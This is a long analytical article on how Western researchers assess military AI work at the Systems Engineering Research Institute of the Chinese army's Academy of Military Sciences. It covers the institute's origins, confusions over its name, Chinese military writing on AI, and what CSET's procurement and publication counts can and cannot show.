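# Western assessments of military AI at the Chinese army's Systems Engineering Research Institute

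## What the institute is and how to identify it

The Systems Engineering Research Institute (系统工程研究院) is part of the Academy of Military Sciences (AMS), the highest research organization of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA is China's military, including its navy and air force. AMS reports to the Central Military Commission, through which the Chinese Communist Party commands the PLA.

The institute came under AMS in 2017, when a reorganization brought engineers and laboratory scientists into what had been mainly an academy of military theorists. Western analysts studying how China might use artificial intelligence in war have watched AMS since then, but they seldom write about this institute by name, and no Western study devoted to it is known. Most of their sources (papers, patents, tenders, press reports) include an organization's name, but the name "systems engineering institute"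 fits several Chinese organizations.

### AMS before and after 2017

AMS dates from 1958. Its central task was to write doctrine, the internal guidance on how forces should fight, from single engagements to whole wars. AMS scholars also wrote editions of the *Science of Military Strategy*, a standard text on Chinese strategic thinking, and drafted the government's defence white papers. AMS had graduate students, but they took their degrees elsewhere. Joel Wuthnow, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, described this older academy and its overhaul in *China's “New” Academy of Military Science* (2019), an article in China Brief, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organization.

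The overhaul was part of a much larger reform, which also included a cut of 300,000 personnel, the conversion of army divisions to brigades and a new system of military education, according to the introduction to a US National Defense University book on the subject. The reform reached AMS in July 2017, when Xi Jinping presented new flags to the heads of three military institutions and told AMS to become a "world-class" one. AMS then absorbed six research institutes, whose work was mostly technical, from the PLA's general departments, headquarters organs that the reform had already abolished. The Central Military Commission put Lieutenant General Yang Xuejun, an engineer and former president of the National University of Defense Technology, in charge of AMS. AMS also regrouped its own theoretical departments into two more institutes, making eight. The table lists them with Wuthnow's English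 names.

| Institute | Chinese name | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| System Engineering Institute | 系统工程研究院 | Former general departments |
| National Defense S&T Innovation Institute | 国防科技创新研究院 | Former general departments |
| Military Medicine Institute | 军事医学研究院 | Former general departments |
| Military Legal Systems Institute | 军事法制研究院 | Former general departments |
| Chemical Defense Institute | 防化研究院 | Former general departments |
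| National Defense Engineering Institute | 国防工程研究院 | Former general departments |
| War Institute | 战争研究院 | Existing AMS departments |
| Military Political Work Institute | 军队政治工作研究院 | Existing AMS departments |

Besides the eight, there were a graduate department and two centres, the Evaluation and Demonstration Center and the Military Science Information Center. This is the structure Wuthnow found at the start of 2019, and its boundaries may have changed since. The China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), a US Air Force research centre on Chinese military aerospace, keeps an undated database of China's defence industrial base. In it, CASI gives a large wind-tunnel and aerodynamics centre the alternative name "Academy of Military Science Aerodynamics Testing Base", but other rows assign that centre to a different part of the PLA, the Strategic Support Force.

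The Academy of Military Science (AMS) publishes figures for its size only for the academy as a whole. Its one-page profile, *军事科学院简介* (2021), claims more than 60 major disciplines, 25 members of China's two national academies of science and engineering, six national key laboratories and over 200 lower-ranking laboratories. The profile does not show how many of these people and laboratories belong to the Systems Engineering Research Institute.

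### Intelligentization and military-civil fusion

Nearly all Western writing on AMS uses two Chinese policy terms. The first is intelligentization (智能化). Stokes (2024), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described it as the last of three stages. Mechanization means fielding modern platforms and equipment. Informatization means linking them to networks such as satellite navigation. Intelligentization means bringing AI, quantum computing, big data and other new technologies into the joint force. The American research organization RAND (2026) treats AI as the core of intelligentization, which it counts among Xi's top priorities. On Stokes's wider definition, though, an AMS project can be "intelligentized" and contain little AI, so the word in a project title is weak evidence that the project relies on AI. According to Wuthnow, the 2017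 reforms aimed chiefly at "informationized local war", which is the middle stage, rather than at intelligentization.

Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), an early Western study of the PLA's interest in AI, appeared months after AMS took in its new institutes. Kania was then an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and worked on Chinese defence innovation.

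Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is the policy of drawing on civilian firms and universities for military technology and of passing military technology to them. It is meant to address an old complaint among PLA planners that civilian and military research were separate and advances in one seldom reached the other. AMS took part by hiring young civilian scientists, 120 in 2017, and by signing research agreements with outside bodies. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has used military contracts to study how far the policy has changed who supplies the PLA. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* reports that eleven of the fifteen organizations that won the most AI-related awards were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties.

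The institute's one documented partnership is a cooperative research centre that it co-sponsored in 2018 with the China Aerospace Academy of Systems Science and Engineering. Wuthnow, in China Brief, mentions the centre in part of one sentence about AMS's new links with civilian universities and research academies, citing a report of 20 April 2018 on the Chinese news site Pengpai. The sentence does not connect the centre with AI. The partner academy had already done state work. The masthead of *Aerospace China* (2018), a quarterly journal, lists it as publisher and the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation as sponsor. That corporation is a state-owned builder of rockets and satellites, and one of the three state firms with the most awards in CSET's data. The centre's research topics, staff, budget and results are unknown, as is whether it still exists.

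### Origins, fields and people

It is unclear which older units went into the institute. Wuthnow traces the six incoming institutes to the general departments as a group and does not say which department ran this one, or under what name. The best lead is a single cell in the CASI database, which lists the owner of one laboratory as the AMS Institute of Systems Engineering, "a.k.a. Beijing Institute of Systems Engineering" (北京系统工程研究所). CASI gives no source for treating the two names as the same institute.

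The AMS institute is a 研究院, while the Beijing Institute of Systems Engineering is a 研究所. English translations use "institute" for both, but a 研究院 is usually larger and may contain several 研究所. AMS's medical institute, for example, is a 研究院, and the database lists a dozen smaller institutes beneath it, including ones for blood transfusion, toxicology and veterinary research. The Beijing institute could therefore be the main predecessor of the AMS institute, one of several units inside it, or a second name for the whole. If it was only one component, its publication record before 2017 covers only part of what the present institute inherited.

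The evidence about the institute's fields is better, though it consists mostly of names. CASI assigns it two defence key laboratories, a class of military research laboratory. One works on the security of information systems. The other has the Chinese title "weapons and equipment systems research" and the official English title "National Key Laboratory for Complex Systems Simulation". Together, the two titles suggest a laboratory that models how many kinds of weapon, sensor and command post would perform as a single force, presumably to help decide what to build and buy. Such work has an obvious use for AI, since decision-making software can be trained and tested in simulated battles. But neither laboratory has AI in its title, and a title cannot show which methods the staff use.

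No AI researcher can be placed in the institute with confidence. Li Deyi, one of China's best-known AI scientists, is an example. Hangzhou Dianzi University's *李德毅* (2019), a biography of an honorary professor, lists a doctorate from Edinburgh, the rank of major general, membership of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the presidency of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. He is known for the "cloud model", a mathematical treatment of uncertain concepts, and has led a large team working on self-driving cars. In *新一代人工智能十问*, a one-page list of ten questions about the next generation of AI, he signs as a researcher of the Academy of Military Science. Neither page names an institute within the academy. His lifelong subjects, computer engineering and large information systems, would suit both the Systems Engineering Research Institute and the National Defense S&T Innovation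 Institute, so they are not enough to place him in either.

### One name, several organizations

In English, the institute appears as the System Engineering Institute (Wuthnow), the Institute of Systems Engineering (CASI) and the Systems Engineering Research Institute, and possibly also as the Beijing Institute of Systems Engineering. Authors often leave out the parent body, so a paper may give only "Institute of Systems Engineering, Beijing" as the address. The research database of the Beijing Institute of Technology, a university with close defence ties, lists a "Systems Engineering Research Institute" among its outside partners, with no parent body and the organization type "Unknown". Although this name exactly matches one of the institute's English names, the match is not enough to identify it.

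The Air Force has a body of almost the same name, the Institute of Systems Engineering of the Air Force Research Academy (空军研究院系统工程所), and that body also has a simulation laboratory. Such laboratories in fact form a family. CASI's database holds at least five, each with one name built on "weapons" or "equipment systems research" and another built on "simulation":

| Laboratory for research on | Its "simulation" name | Parent body |
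|---|---|---|
| Weapons and equipment systems | Complex systems | AMS Institute of Systems Engineering |
| Air Force weapons and equipment systems | Complex aviation systems | Air Force Research Academy, Institute of Systems Engineering |
| Army weapons and equipment systems | Ground complex systems | Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission |
| Naval weapons and equipment systems | Complex ship systems (probable) | Navy Research Academy |
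| Electronic information equipment systems | Complex electronic systems | Space Engineering University |

Suppose an analyst finds an English-language paper on software that learns to plan air combat. The authors give their address as "Institute of Systems Engineering, Beijing" and thank a "Key Laboratory for Complex Systems Simulation". A search of the database leads to AMS, so the analyst reports that the PLA's highest research body, which writes its doctrine, is working on automated air combat. But the authors may work for the Air Force, which has a laboratory whose name differs from that of the AMS laboratory only by the word "aviation". That word is sometimes dropped. The database's compilers note that another Air Force laboratory, which studies plasma dynamics, often leaves both "Defense" and "Aviation" out of its name, especially in international settings. The analyst's mistake would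 matter because it is much more ordinary for a service to study its own aircraft than for a central academy to prepare new doctrine for all the services.

Chinese text removes much, but not all, of this confusion. The database gives the academy's name as 军事科学研究院 in the AMS laboratory's row, but uses the usual 军事科学院 for the information-security laboratory. An exact search for the usual name would therefore miss one of the institute's two laboratories. Translations are also inconsistent. The same database renders 空军研究院 as "Air Force Research Institute" in one row and "Air Force Research Academy" in another.

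The institute can also be confused with its sister body inside AMS, 国防科技创新研究院, which has its own AI research centre and is therefore the most likely source of AI work that outsiders might wrongly credit to the Systems Engineering Research Institute. The sister body's usual English name is the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology, but Wuthnow uses a different one, and an online researcher profile, *Ruihao Li*, has a third, the "National Academy of Defense Technology Innovation". When an author or journal shortens the affiliation to "Academy of Military Science", readers cannot tell the two institutes apart.

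Western studies often cannot attribute views more specifically than to AMS. *The PRC considers military AI ethics* reports the concerns of AI specialists at AMS, including who is responsible when an intelligent weapon destroys a civilian target by mistake and whether commercial AI systems might leak data about PLA personnel. Because the study names no institute, these concerns are evidence of debate within the academy but cannot be attributed to the Systems Engineering Research Institute.

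In September 2024, a team at the Academy of Military Science (AMS) advertised for graduate students in *军事科学院2025年选拔招录硕士和博士研究生的通知* (2024). The team's work covers systems for testing and evaluating AI, tools that trace where computer code came from, tools that detect vulnerabilities, and standards for supply-chain security. An analyst could easily attribute this work to the institute because it is close to the subject of the institute's information-security laboratory. But the notice gives only a contact name, a telephone number and an email address, and doesn't mention an institute or laboratory. It shows that somebody at AMS was building AI evaluation systems in 2024. To credit the institute, an analyst would need a second document that links the same team or contact to the full Chinese name, 军事科学院系统工程研究院.

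Even the full name identifies the institute only in documents written since the reform. Until the first round of reforms, in late 2015 and 2016, the units that became the institute belonged to the general departments, and their staff listed other affiliations. "Academy of Military Science" on a paper from before July 2017 refers to the old academy, which worked mainly on doctrine.

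## Judgments drawn from Chinese military writing

Western analysts base much of what they believe about AMS and AI on what Chinese officers, engineers and scholars publish. These analysts read the newspaper PLA Daily, journals such as *China Military Science* (an AMS publication), textbooks, the PLA's dictionary of military terms and official biographies. Such texts show fairly well what the writers hope or fear AI will do in war, but they reveal much less about what the PLA can already do and rarely mention individual institutes.

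### Weighing a text by its author

Analysts look up who wrote a text and what post the author held, because a general who makes a prediction about AI may, unlike a junior lecturer, be in a position to order the work. Kania did so throughout the endnotes of *Battlefield Singularity*. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who predicted that AI would lead to a "profound military revolution", directed the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, which helps steer the PLA's research. Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, who wrote about unmanned combat, was a vice president of the PLA's National Defense University. The Politburo had invited Xiao to speak on military innovation in August 2014, with Xi Jinping presiding. Kania took the invitation as a sign that Xiao's views had high-level attention and perhaps support.

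Judged by its author's rank, an article by He Lei, a vice president of AMS, carries more weight than one by Yuan Yi, an AMS researcher who asked in January 2017 whether AI would command future wars. But even a senior author may be speaking only for himself. Kania found no formal PLA strategy for AI in 2017 and thought technical officers and commanders probably disagreed about it.

The intended audience matters too. When a missile designer told the English-language China Daily that future cruise missiles would have a very high level of AI, Kania noted that the choice of language suggested a Western readership. For the CSET study *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) chose Chinese-language journal articles because Chinese defence experts were writing for one another and had little reason to mislead on purpose.

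### What PLA writers wanted from AI

In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania argued that the PLA saw AI as a chance to stop chasing the US military and change the terms of the competition. PLA writers called this "overtaking on the bend" (弯道超车). The PLA had been slow to adopt information technology, and its strategists feared falling a generation behind again.

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the match did much to shape PLA thinking. PLA thinkers, including some from AMS, held workshops on what it meant for military command. Some concluded that a machine able to plan a game of Go might one day help to plan a campaign. A few went further and expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. Commanders would then supervise machines without approving each action.

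Kania inferred that the PLA might be more willing than the US military to take people out of such decisions, but her evidence is mixed. PLA commanders tend to distrust their subordinates and keep authority at the top, which could lead them to prefer a machine to a junior officer or to refuse to give a machine control. She also found little PLA discussion of the legal and ethical questions. Later writing was more cautious. Bresnick found that many Chinese experts, in articles published from 2020 to 2022, worried that unreliable AI could start or widen a war, kill civilians or fire on friendly forces. Some of those experts worked at civilian universities, so their views may not reflect those of PLA commanders.

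In her 2017 report, Kania describes AMS mainly as the old academy of theorists. Neither the chapter on relevant organizations nor the appendix of research bodies lists the Systems Engineering Research Institute. Kania thought the PLA was especially interested in AI for simulation, war-gaming and command, which are close to the institute's apparent fields, but the leading figures in her account of these subjects worked elsewhere. Major General Hu Xiaofeng, who studied war-gaming, was at the PLA's National Defense University, and Liu Zhong, who worked on command software, was at the National University of Defense Technology.

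Kania's view of AMS changed as the reform became visible. In her May 2018 post *Incubating Innovation?*, she suggested that AMS could become a technological "incubator" for the PLA, and Wuthnow endorsed this judgment in China Brief. In June 2019 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, she placed AMS's AI centre, with several hundred researchers, in the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. Their number therefore cannot be used as an estimate for the Systems Engineering Research Institute.

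These analysts also rely on one another. Bresnick cites Kania's 2019 testimony for his statement that the PLA directed AMS to combine new technologies with new operational concepts. He cites her 2021 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* for the belief among Chinese officials that AI could transform warfare. When Wuthnow, Kania and Bresnick agree about AMS, they are therefore not reporting three independent findings.

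### A possible predecessor

Kania did not name the institute in those lists, but she did describe the 61st Research Institute, which may have been one of its predecessors. She said the 61st belonged to the Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission. It played a central part in building the PLA's integrated command platform, the shared software through which different forces receive orders and information. Its deputy director was Li Deyi, the AI scientist who later signed as an AMS researcher. Kania thought the 61st might play an important role in bringing AI into military command, though its work was hard to follow, perhaps because it could not publish the sensitive parts.

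Another engineer, Yu Quan, provides the link to the institute. Kania wrote that the 61st Research Institute, and probably the 63rd, held patents on cognitive radio, which senses which frequencies are in use and adapts to them. She cited a December 2012 patent in Yu's name as an example. China Daily's *Yu Quan* (2022) placed him at AMS's "System Engineering Research Institute" as head of a key laboratory for the security of information systems. CASI's database assigns a laboratory on that subject to the same institute, so this part of the identification is fairly secure. Yu is a senior scientist, but his other posts, in communications engineering and cyberspace security, do not make him an AI researcher.

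It is less certain that his old unit moved with him. Kania does not specify in her endnote whether the patent came from the 61st or the 63rd, and Yu and Li may each have just changed jobs. In November 2017, after AMS had absorbed its new institutes, she still placed the 61st under the Equipment Development Department, although her sources may have predated the change. The Beijing Institute of Systems Engineering also remains a candidate, and both leads could be correct.

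An analyst could test whether the AMS institute inherited the 61st by following a group of authors from the 61st. If most of them changed their stated affiliation to the institute soon after July 2017, the reform probably moved the whole unit. In that case, the institute would have inherited experience with the command software into which the PLA wanted to introduce AI, and many of its older papers and patents would be under the 61st's name.

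### Whether the merger joined technology to doctrine

Kania's "incubator" was a place where new technology would develop. Wuthnow, in China Brief, thought the reform mattered more because, if it worked, it would put engineers in regular contact with the people who write doctrine. Without the merger, the institutes that AMS took over would have continued the innovative projects they were already running, and the PLA could still have hired civilian scientists into other organizations.

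Wuthnow had good evidence that the PLA's leaders wanted closer integration of military theory and technology. Xi called for it when he presented the new flags in July 2017, and again when he inspected AMS in May 2018. Integration was also lacking. The 2013 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy* had almost nothing on how AI, robotics or quantum computing might affect strategy, partly because some of these technologies were new, but also because doctrine writers had little contact with the PLA's own scientists and even less with civilian ones.

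Official media soon reported success. By May 2018 PLA Daily was crediting AMS with more than 3,300 research tasks and over 100 high-level reports to its superiors. Other papers praised a diesel fuel made from coal and a new laboratory at the War Institute, AMS's institute for operational theory, which had built models to simulate joint campaigns. Wuthnow compared these reports with what people at AMS had told him. Scholars there still worked mostly within their own communities, at scattered sites in and outside Beijing, and examples of cooperation between institutes were scarce. Even the War Institute's laboratory, as the press described it, was the work of one institute. His contacts' account is more credible than the press reports because they were admitting to slow progress, though he does not give their number or their institutes. Their account also describes AMS about eighteen months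 after the merger, when most large organizations would still have been settling in.

Wuthnow proposed three signs outsiders could use to judge later progress: institutes moving to shared sites, press reports of successful cooperation, and papers by authors from different institutes. These are not equally useful, since a shared site makes contact easier but does not prove that anyone works together. Press reports are also uncertain evidence, because PLA media were praising AMS within a year of the merger, when cooperation was still rare.

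Joint papers are the best evidence of the three because they result from the cooperation itself. A paper on AI in joint operations from the Systems Engineering Research Institute and the War Institute would be the kind of evidence Wuthnow needs for his argument. But an analyst who relies on shortened English-language affiliations could mistake a paper by two AMS institutes for the work of one and undercount cooperation. A proper count would need the full Chinese affiliations from before and after 2017.

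The most direct test is new doctrine that uses the technology, but Wuthnow expected the PLA's next generation of doctrinal regulations to be mostly classified. Bresnick's sentence about AMS, written five years later, does not settle the matter either, because Bresnick, citing testimony from 2019, describes what the PLA told AMS to do and not whether the institutes did it.

### Obstacles that Chinese authors describe

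Kania and Wuthnow mostly studied what the PLA hoped to gain from AI, while Bresnick studied the problems Chinese experts saw. He searched a large Chinese journal database for articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts combined AI or machine learning with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" or "strategic stability". He read the 130 relevant articles in full and concentrated on 59 that discussed barriers to military AI. Of these, 20 came from authors at PLA organizations, 16 from the defence industry and 12 from civilian universities. The other 11 had authors at ministries or unrelated companies, or gave no affiliation.

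Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead. The table gives examples of the problems they described and of their proposed responses.

| Area | Problems described | Proposed responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | Users cannot see why a system recommends an action; altered inputs can fool neural networks | Caution in applying AI |
| Data | Some records exist only on paper; China has not fought a war for over four decades; exercises are milder than combat | Methods that learn from few examples; simulated data; help from commercial firms |
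| Network security | An enemy could corrupt training data or take control of a system | Networks that trust no user or device by default |
| Sensors | Chinese sensors trail the best foreign ones and perform poorly under water | State support for manufacturers; large numbers of sensors to make up for quality |
| Communications | Drone links suffer from jamming and delay; long-range links under water barely work | 5G; networks that reorganize themselves when links fail |
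| Standards | Developers lack common rules for data, algorithms and equipment | Shared technical standards |
| Testing | No one can test an autonomous weapon in every situation; trials are expensive | Standard test data; simulation; special test sites |

Bresnick points out that the US military also struggles to build AI it can trust, manage its data and protect its networks. He thinks data collection, high-end sensors, standards and testing are more specific concerns for the PLA. Of these, standards and testing matter most for a systems engineering institute, because the PLA wants to link many weapons, sensors and command posts into one system. A drone that passes its own tests may still fail in a swarm. The AMS team that was recruiting students in 2024 to work on AI evaluation was addressing a gap these authors had described a few years earlier, though no source shows which institute the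 team belonged to.

The study does not show whether anyone at the institute wrote any of the articles in its sample. Bresnick lists the seven most common affiliations, led by the National University of Defense Technology with 14, and no AMS body is among them. The lowest count on the list is four, so the sample could still include a few AMS authors. His endnotes give authors and titles but not employers, and eight of the articles had no listed affiliation.

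The institute's absence is also less significant because the search would have found an article on AI for command or simulation only if its title or abstract contained one of the listed words. A researcher interested in the institute could check where the authors cited in the endnotes work, then search the same database for 军事科学院系统工程研究院 together with terms for command, simulation and evaluation.

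### Ambition, advocacy and capability

The main objection to all these judgments is that an article about AI may show only what its author wants or is seeking money for, and the analysts largely accept this. Kania called her analysis "somewhat speculative" and said she could not judge how sophisticated the reported advances were without more technical detail. She also expected the PLA's services to use the leadership's interest in AI to compete for resources, so an officer who writes that AI will decide the next war may be arguing for a larger budget.

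In December 2015, Chinese media published admiring profiles of Liu Zhong, describing his years of work on software to help commanders plan and decide faster. They reported that his team had finished an advanced system and that some units had received it, at least for trials. Kania concluded that the PLA "may already have achieved significant progress" in this area, but added that there was no detailed information on how the system worked or how much of it was intelligent. The profiles were meant to praise Liu. They are reasonable evidence that a system existed and left the laboratory, but not that it helped anyone make better decisions.

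Admissions of weakness look more reliable, since criticizing the PLA can harm a Chinese author's career. But people also complain when they want support. In Bresnick's study, the main source on the poor state of Chinese sensors was the vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance, who went on to ask for government funding for the industry. Bresnick also thought authors at a Tsinghua University laboratory may have overstated China's backwardness when they called its military AI "still in its infancy".

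Because open criticism is risky, Bresnick treated an author's recommendation to develop a technology as evidence that the PLA lacked it or needed to improve it. This inference is often sensible, but authors also recommend improving things that already work. Some of the concerns may also have come from abroad. One of the articles he cites most often, in over a dozen endnotes, is about the US Army's difficulties with AI. A reviewer of the study suggested that a Chinese warning that cyberattacks could lead to armed conflict might repeat an American argument.

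Bresnick acknowledges that civilian authors probably cannot see secret programmes, that PLA authors may not know about the latest work either, and that those who do know are unlikely to publish it. He therefore claims to report the authors' perceptions, not their influence. The articles' remarks that AI could handle only narrow tasks and could not reason describe the systems of 2020 to 2022 and no longer hold. The lack of combat data is a more lasting problem, because the PLA has not fought a recent war and better software does not change that.

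## What CSET's counts of purchases and papers show

Articles by Chinese officers and engineers mostly show what the writers hope for. Purchase records and research papers are better evidence of what PLA organizations actually do, and CSET has done three large studies of purchases and one of papers. These studies are most informative about the PLA as a whole. They include a firm count of AMS purchases in 2020, but that count only loosely limits how many the Systems Engineering Research Institute could have made.

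A military purchase produces two useful kinds of notice. In a request for proposal, the buyer describes what it wants and invites bids, which shows demand. A contract award notice names the winning bidder. It is evidence that the buyer made a purchase, but not that the product arrived, worked or reached a fighting unit.

### From 66,207 notices to 343 AI contracts

Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, started from 66,207 notices that PLA units and state-owned defence firms published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Of these, 21,086 announced that a supplier had won an order for equipment, which here includes software. The authors kept the 18,354 public ones, since these gave details such as the buyer and the winner. (One of their tables adds up to 18,573 public awards, but the difference is too small to matter.)

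They then searched the contract names for 14 terms, including "intelligent", "unmanned", "algorithm" and "learning", and found 523 matches. Many had nothing to do with AI. For example, "learning" also matched contracts for military education, and "automatic" matched ones for factory machinery. After reading the names and descriptions, they removed 180 contracts and kept 343, or 1.9 percent of the public awards.

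This is a broad definition of AI. The 343 contracts include off-the-shelf drones, "intelligent" weather monitoring and "intelligent" power distribution, and the notices rarely explain what methods a product uses. The search could also miss relevant contracts, because it covered only contract names and the 14 terms did not include "simulation" or "decision support". It would have missed a war-gaming program with a plain title, even one that trained its simulated opponents by machine learning. CSET used Elicit, an AI research assistant, to check 1,000 rows of the original data for such gaps. Elicit flagged a few extra contracts, none of them really about AI. That suggests the gaps are rare, but 1,000 rows are a small sample.

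Most of the 343 contracts were for uses not closely related to the institute's apparent fields. Autonomous vehicles accounted for 121 and intelligence and surveillance for 63, compared with 22 for simulation and training and 15 for command and control. The smaller figures are uncertain because when Elicit sorted the contracts by use, its categories matched the authors' only half the time at first, and 62 percent of the time after one author had recoded some of the data.

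The contracts were also cheap. The 205 with a stated price averaged about $240,000, and the largest was $3 million. CSET multiplied AI's 1.9 percent share of contracts by a likely equipment budget of $86 billion to estimate that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. It calls this a minimum because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret. But CSET treated AI's share of contracts as its share of spending, and much of an equipment budget presumably goes on ships, aircraft and missiles, so the $1.6 billion is better read as a rough order of magnitude.

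### AMS as a buyer

AMS placed 34 of the 343 contracts, making it the fifth-largest buyer. State firms appear among the buyers because official procurement records treat them as extensions of the PLA.

| Buyer | AI-related contracts, April–November 2020 | Share of the 343 |
|---|---|---|
| China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation | 82 | 24% |
| Strategic Support Force (then the PLA's space, cyber and information branch) | 65 | 19% |
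| Ground Force | 58 | 17% |
| Navy | 51 | 15% |
| AMS | 34 | 10% |
| Air Force | 10 | 3% |
| Aero Engine Corporation of China | 8 | 2% |

The Systems Engineering Research Institute is one of the more technical parts of AMS, but the figures do not show whether it was a substantial buyer of AI. AMS's 34 contracts are about 10 percent of the total, and the table does not divide them by institute. From the table alone, the institute could have placed anywhere from none to all of them. Neither the text of the study nor its endnotes mention the institute.

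Even the upper limit of 34 covers only public awards. The PLA had marked about a quarter of the 66,207 notices confidential or secret, and CSET did not search these for AI contracts. Other purchases probably never entered the collection. An institute with no public AI contracts might still have bought a great deal of AI.

CSET described two of AMS's contracts. Under one, in August 2020, AMS ordered "intelligent satellite simulation software" from Hunan Gaozhi Technology, a company that sells high-resolution cameras and video-analysis servers. CSET grouped the order with others for satellites that could adjust their own orbits or manoeuvre close to other objects in space, but AMS was buying a simulation, and nothing in the description shows that it was building such a satellite. The institute is a plausible customer because it has a simulation laboratory, but many kinds of research body could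 use simulation software.

The other contract was for an automated code-testing platform from Anwise Global Technology, a company founded in 2016 that mainly serves military aerospace and electronics. The platform may not involve AI, since programmers routinely automate tests with ordinary scripts. CSET probably counted the contract because its name contained the Chinese for "automatic". Code testing is close to the work of the institute's information-security laboratory and of the AMS team that was recruiting students in 2024, but that similarity doesn't establish who the buyer was. In place of the buyer's details, the endnote has only "Information available upon request".

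### Narrowing the range

CSET has since made some of that information public in *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, which contains all 343 contract notices. Besides the large organization that placed each order, the data list the end user, meaning the particular unit or firm that intended to use the product. CSET could identify the end user for 232 contracts and left the entry blank for the other 111.

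An analyst could therefore check the end-user column for AMS's 34 contracts. Suppose it names an end user for 22 of them, and the institute is the end user for four. Eighteen would then belong to others and 12 would be unknown, so the institute's total would be between 4 and 16, instead of between 0 and 34. If most of the column's blanks are among AMS's contracts, though, the range will hardly narrow.

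CSET warns that the machine translations it added often get the names of Chinese organizations wrong, so it is better to search the Chinese text. Some PLA units sign notices with a cover number instead of a name. The PLA blanked out parts of certain notices, and CSET removed telephone numbers and email addresses, which might have linked an unnamed buyer to a known laboratory. Researchers and journalists can ask CSET for the removed details. Fedasiuk and colleagues date the code-testing contract to March 2020, but CSET says the released notices run from April to November, so it is best to search for the contract by the supplier's name.

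### Papers by PLA authors

Papers show what an organization's own staff study, rather than what it gets from others. *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces* (Murdick, Chou and colleagues, 2021) counts AI papers from 2010 to 2019 by authors in the PLA, the paramilitary People's Armed Police and the Ministry of Public Security. It credits a paper to an organization if at least one author gave that organization as an employer, without checking whether anyone held a second post.

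CSET sorted the papers by subject using a map of the world's scientific literature, which groups papers that often cite one another into clusters. It labeled a cluster with a field, such as computer vision or robotics, if at least a quarter of the cluster's papers belonged to that field and no other field was more common. It put AI clusters outside computer vision, language processing and robotics into a general category. This left 13,093 papers by security-force authors.

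The results list the Air Force, Navy and Rocket Force in separate rows but group AMS with the Ground Force, the National University of Defense Technology, the Strategic Support Force, the Equipment Development Department and others. That combined row has 6,740 papers, just over half the total. The published table doesn't divide these papers by organization, so it doesn't show how many came from the institute.

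Knowing the institute's history would not help with this table either. The 61st Research Institute, one of its possible predecessors, belonged to the Equipment Development Department, so its papers would fall in the same row. The institute joined AMS only in July 2017, so about three-quarters of the period predates its present form.

Even a separate total for AMS could mislead, because AMS includes a large medical institute. Murdick and colleagues found that 13 percent of the PLA's AI papers had an author at a hospital or another medical body. A rise in AMS's AI papers might come from doctors using software to read scans.

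The study is more useful as a guide to where to search. About 93 percent of the security forces' AI papers appeared only in the Chinese database China National Knowledge Infrastructure, so finding nothing from the institute in English-language journals means very little. From 2017 to 2019, the security forces' output on all subjects fell by about 3 percent a year, while their AI papers increased by about 18 percent a year. PLA authors wrote most of those AI papers, but the increase cannot be credited to AMS or its reorganization.

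### The 2025 count of suppliers

CSET studied purchases again, using data from 2023 and 2024. It used keywords and language models to find 2,857 notices of AI-related awards to 1,560 organizations. It then looked closely at the 338 organizations that had won at least two awards.

State firms and research institutions with defence ties dominate the top of the ranking. Yet close to three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, and together these won 764 contracts, more than either the state firms or the research institutions. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. Fedasiuk and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2020, when private companies won 61 percent of the AI contracts. The ranking and the totals are consistent if a few big state groups win many contracts each and many small companies win a few each. CSET also credited subsidiaries' contracts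 to their parents, which moves the big groups up the ranking. It relied on companies' own disclosures to classify them as having no state ownership, and thinks many of them almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

This adds little about AMS, because CSET set out to describe the sellers. In its summary, CSET singles out three state firms, seven universities close to the defence industry and affiliates of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a civilian body. The absence of AMS is unsurprising, since in 2020 it ranked high as a buyer but did not appear among the top suppliers. A ranking of suppliers also cannot show which institute inside AMS ordered something.

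The PLA seemed to be buying more AI. CSET counted 1,039 AI-related awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 percent (CSET's text gives 16). The value of the awards rose by 12.5 percent. The 1,249 awards are not comparable with the 343 from 2020, so the two figures do not show that AI purchases more than tripled. For the earlier study, CSET searched contract names for fixed terms and excluded automated manufacturing. For the later one, it used language models and included smart manufacturing, robotics and virtual reality. The typical size of a contract changed less. The 2,090 awards with a stated value came to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each.

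### What the PLA asked for in 2023 and 2024

Award notices often give only a short title for the product, while requests for proposal have more detail because bidders need to know what to build. For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They translated the requests with a language model, then read a large subset on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, checking the translations against the Chinese originals.

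The two priorities that stand out are software that helps commanders make decisions and sensing, above all finding US naval forces on and under the sea. Some of the decision software requested would collect news, social media and business data to predict unrest, political tension or natural disasters. Other requests dealt with combat, including one for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. CSET argues that such software matters especially to the PLA, which sees it as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps.

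Decision support looked minor in 2020, when 15 of 343 contracts were for command and control. Fedasiuk and colleagues suspected at the time that the important projects were secret. The later requests show that the PLA now asks for decision-support systems openly and in some detail, but not how fast demand grew. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by task because many were vague and others covered several tasks.

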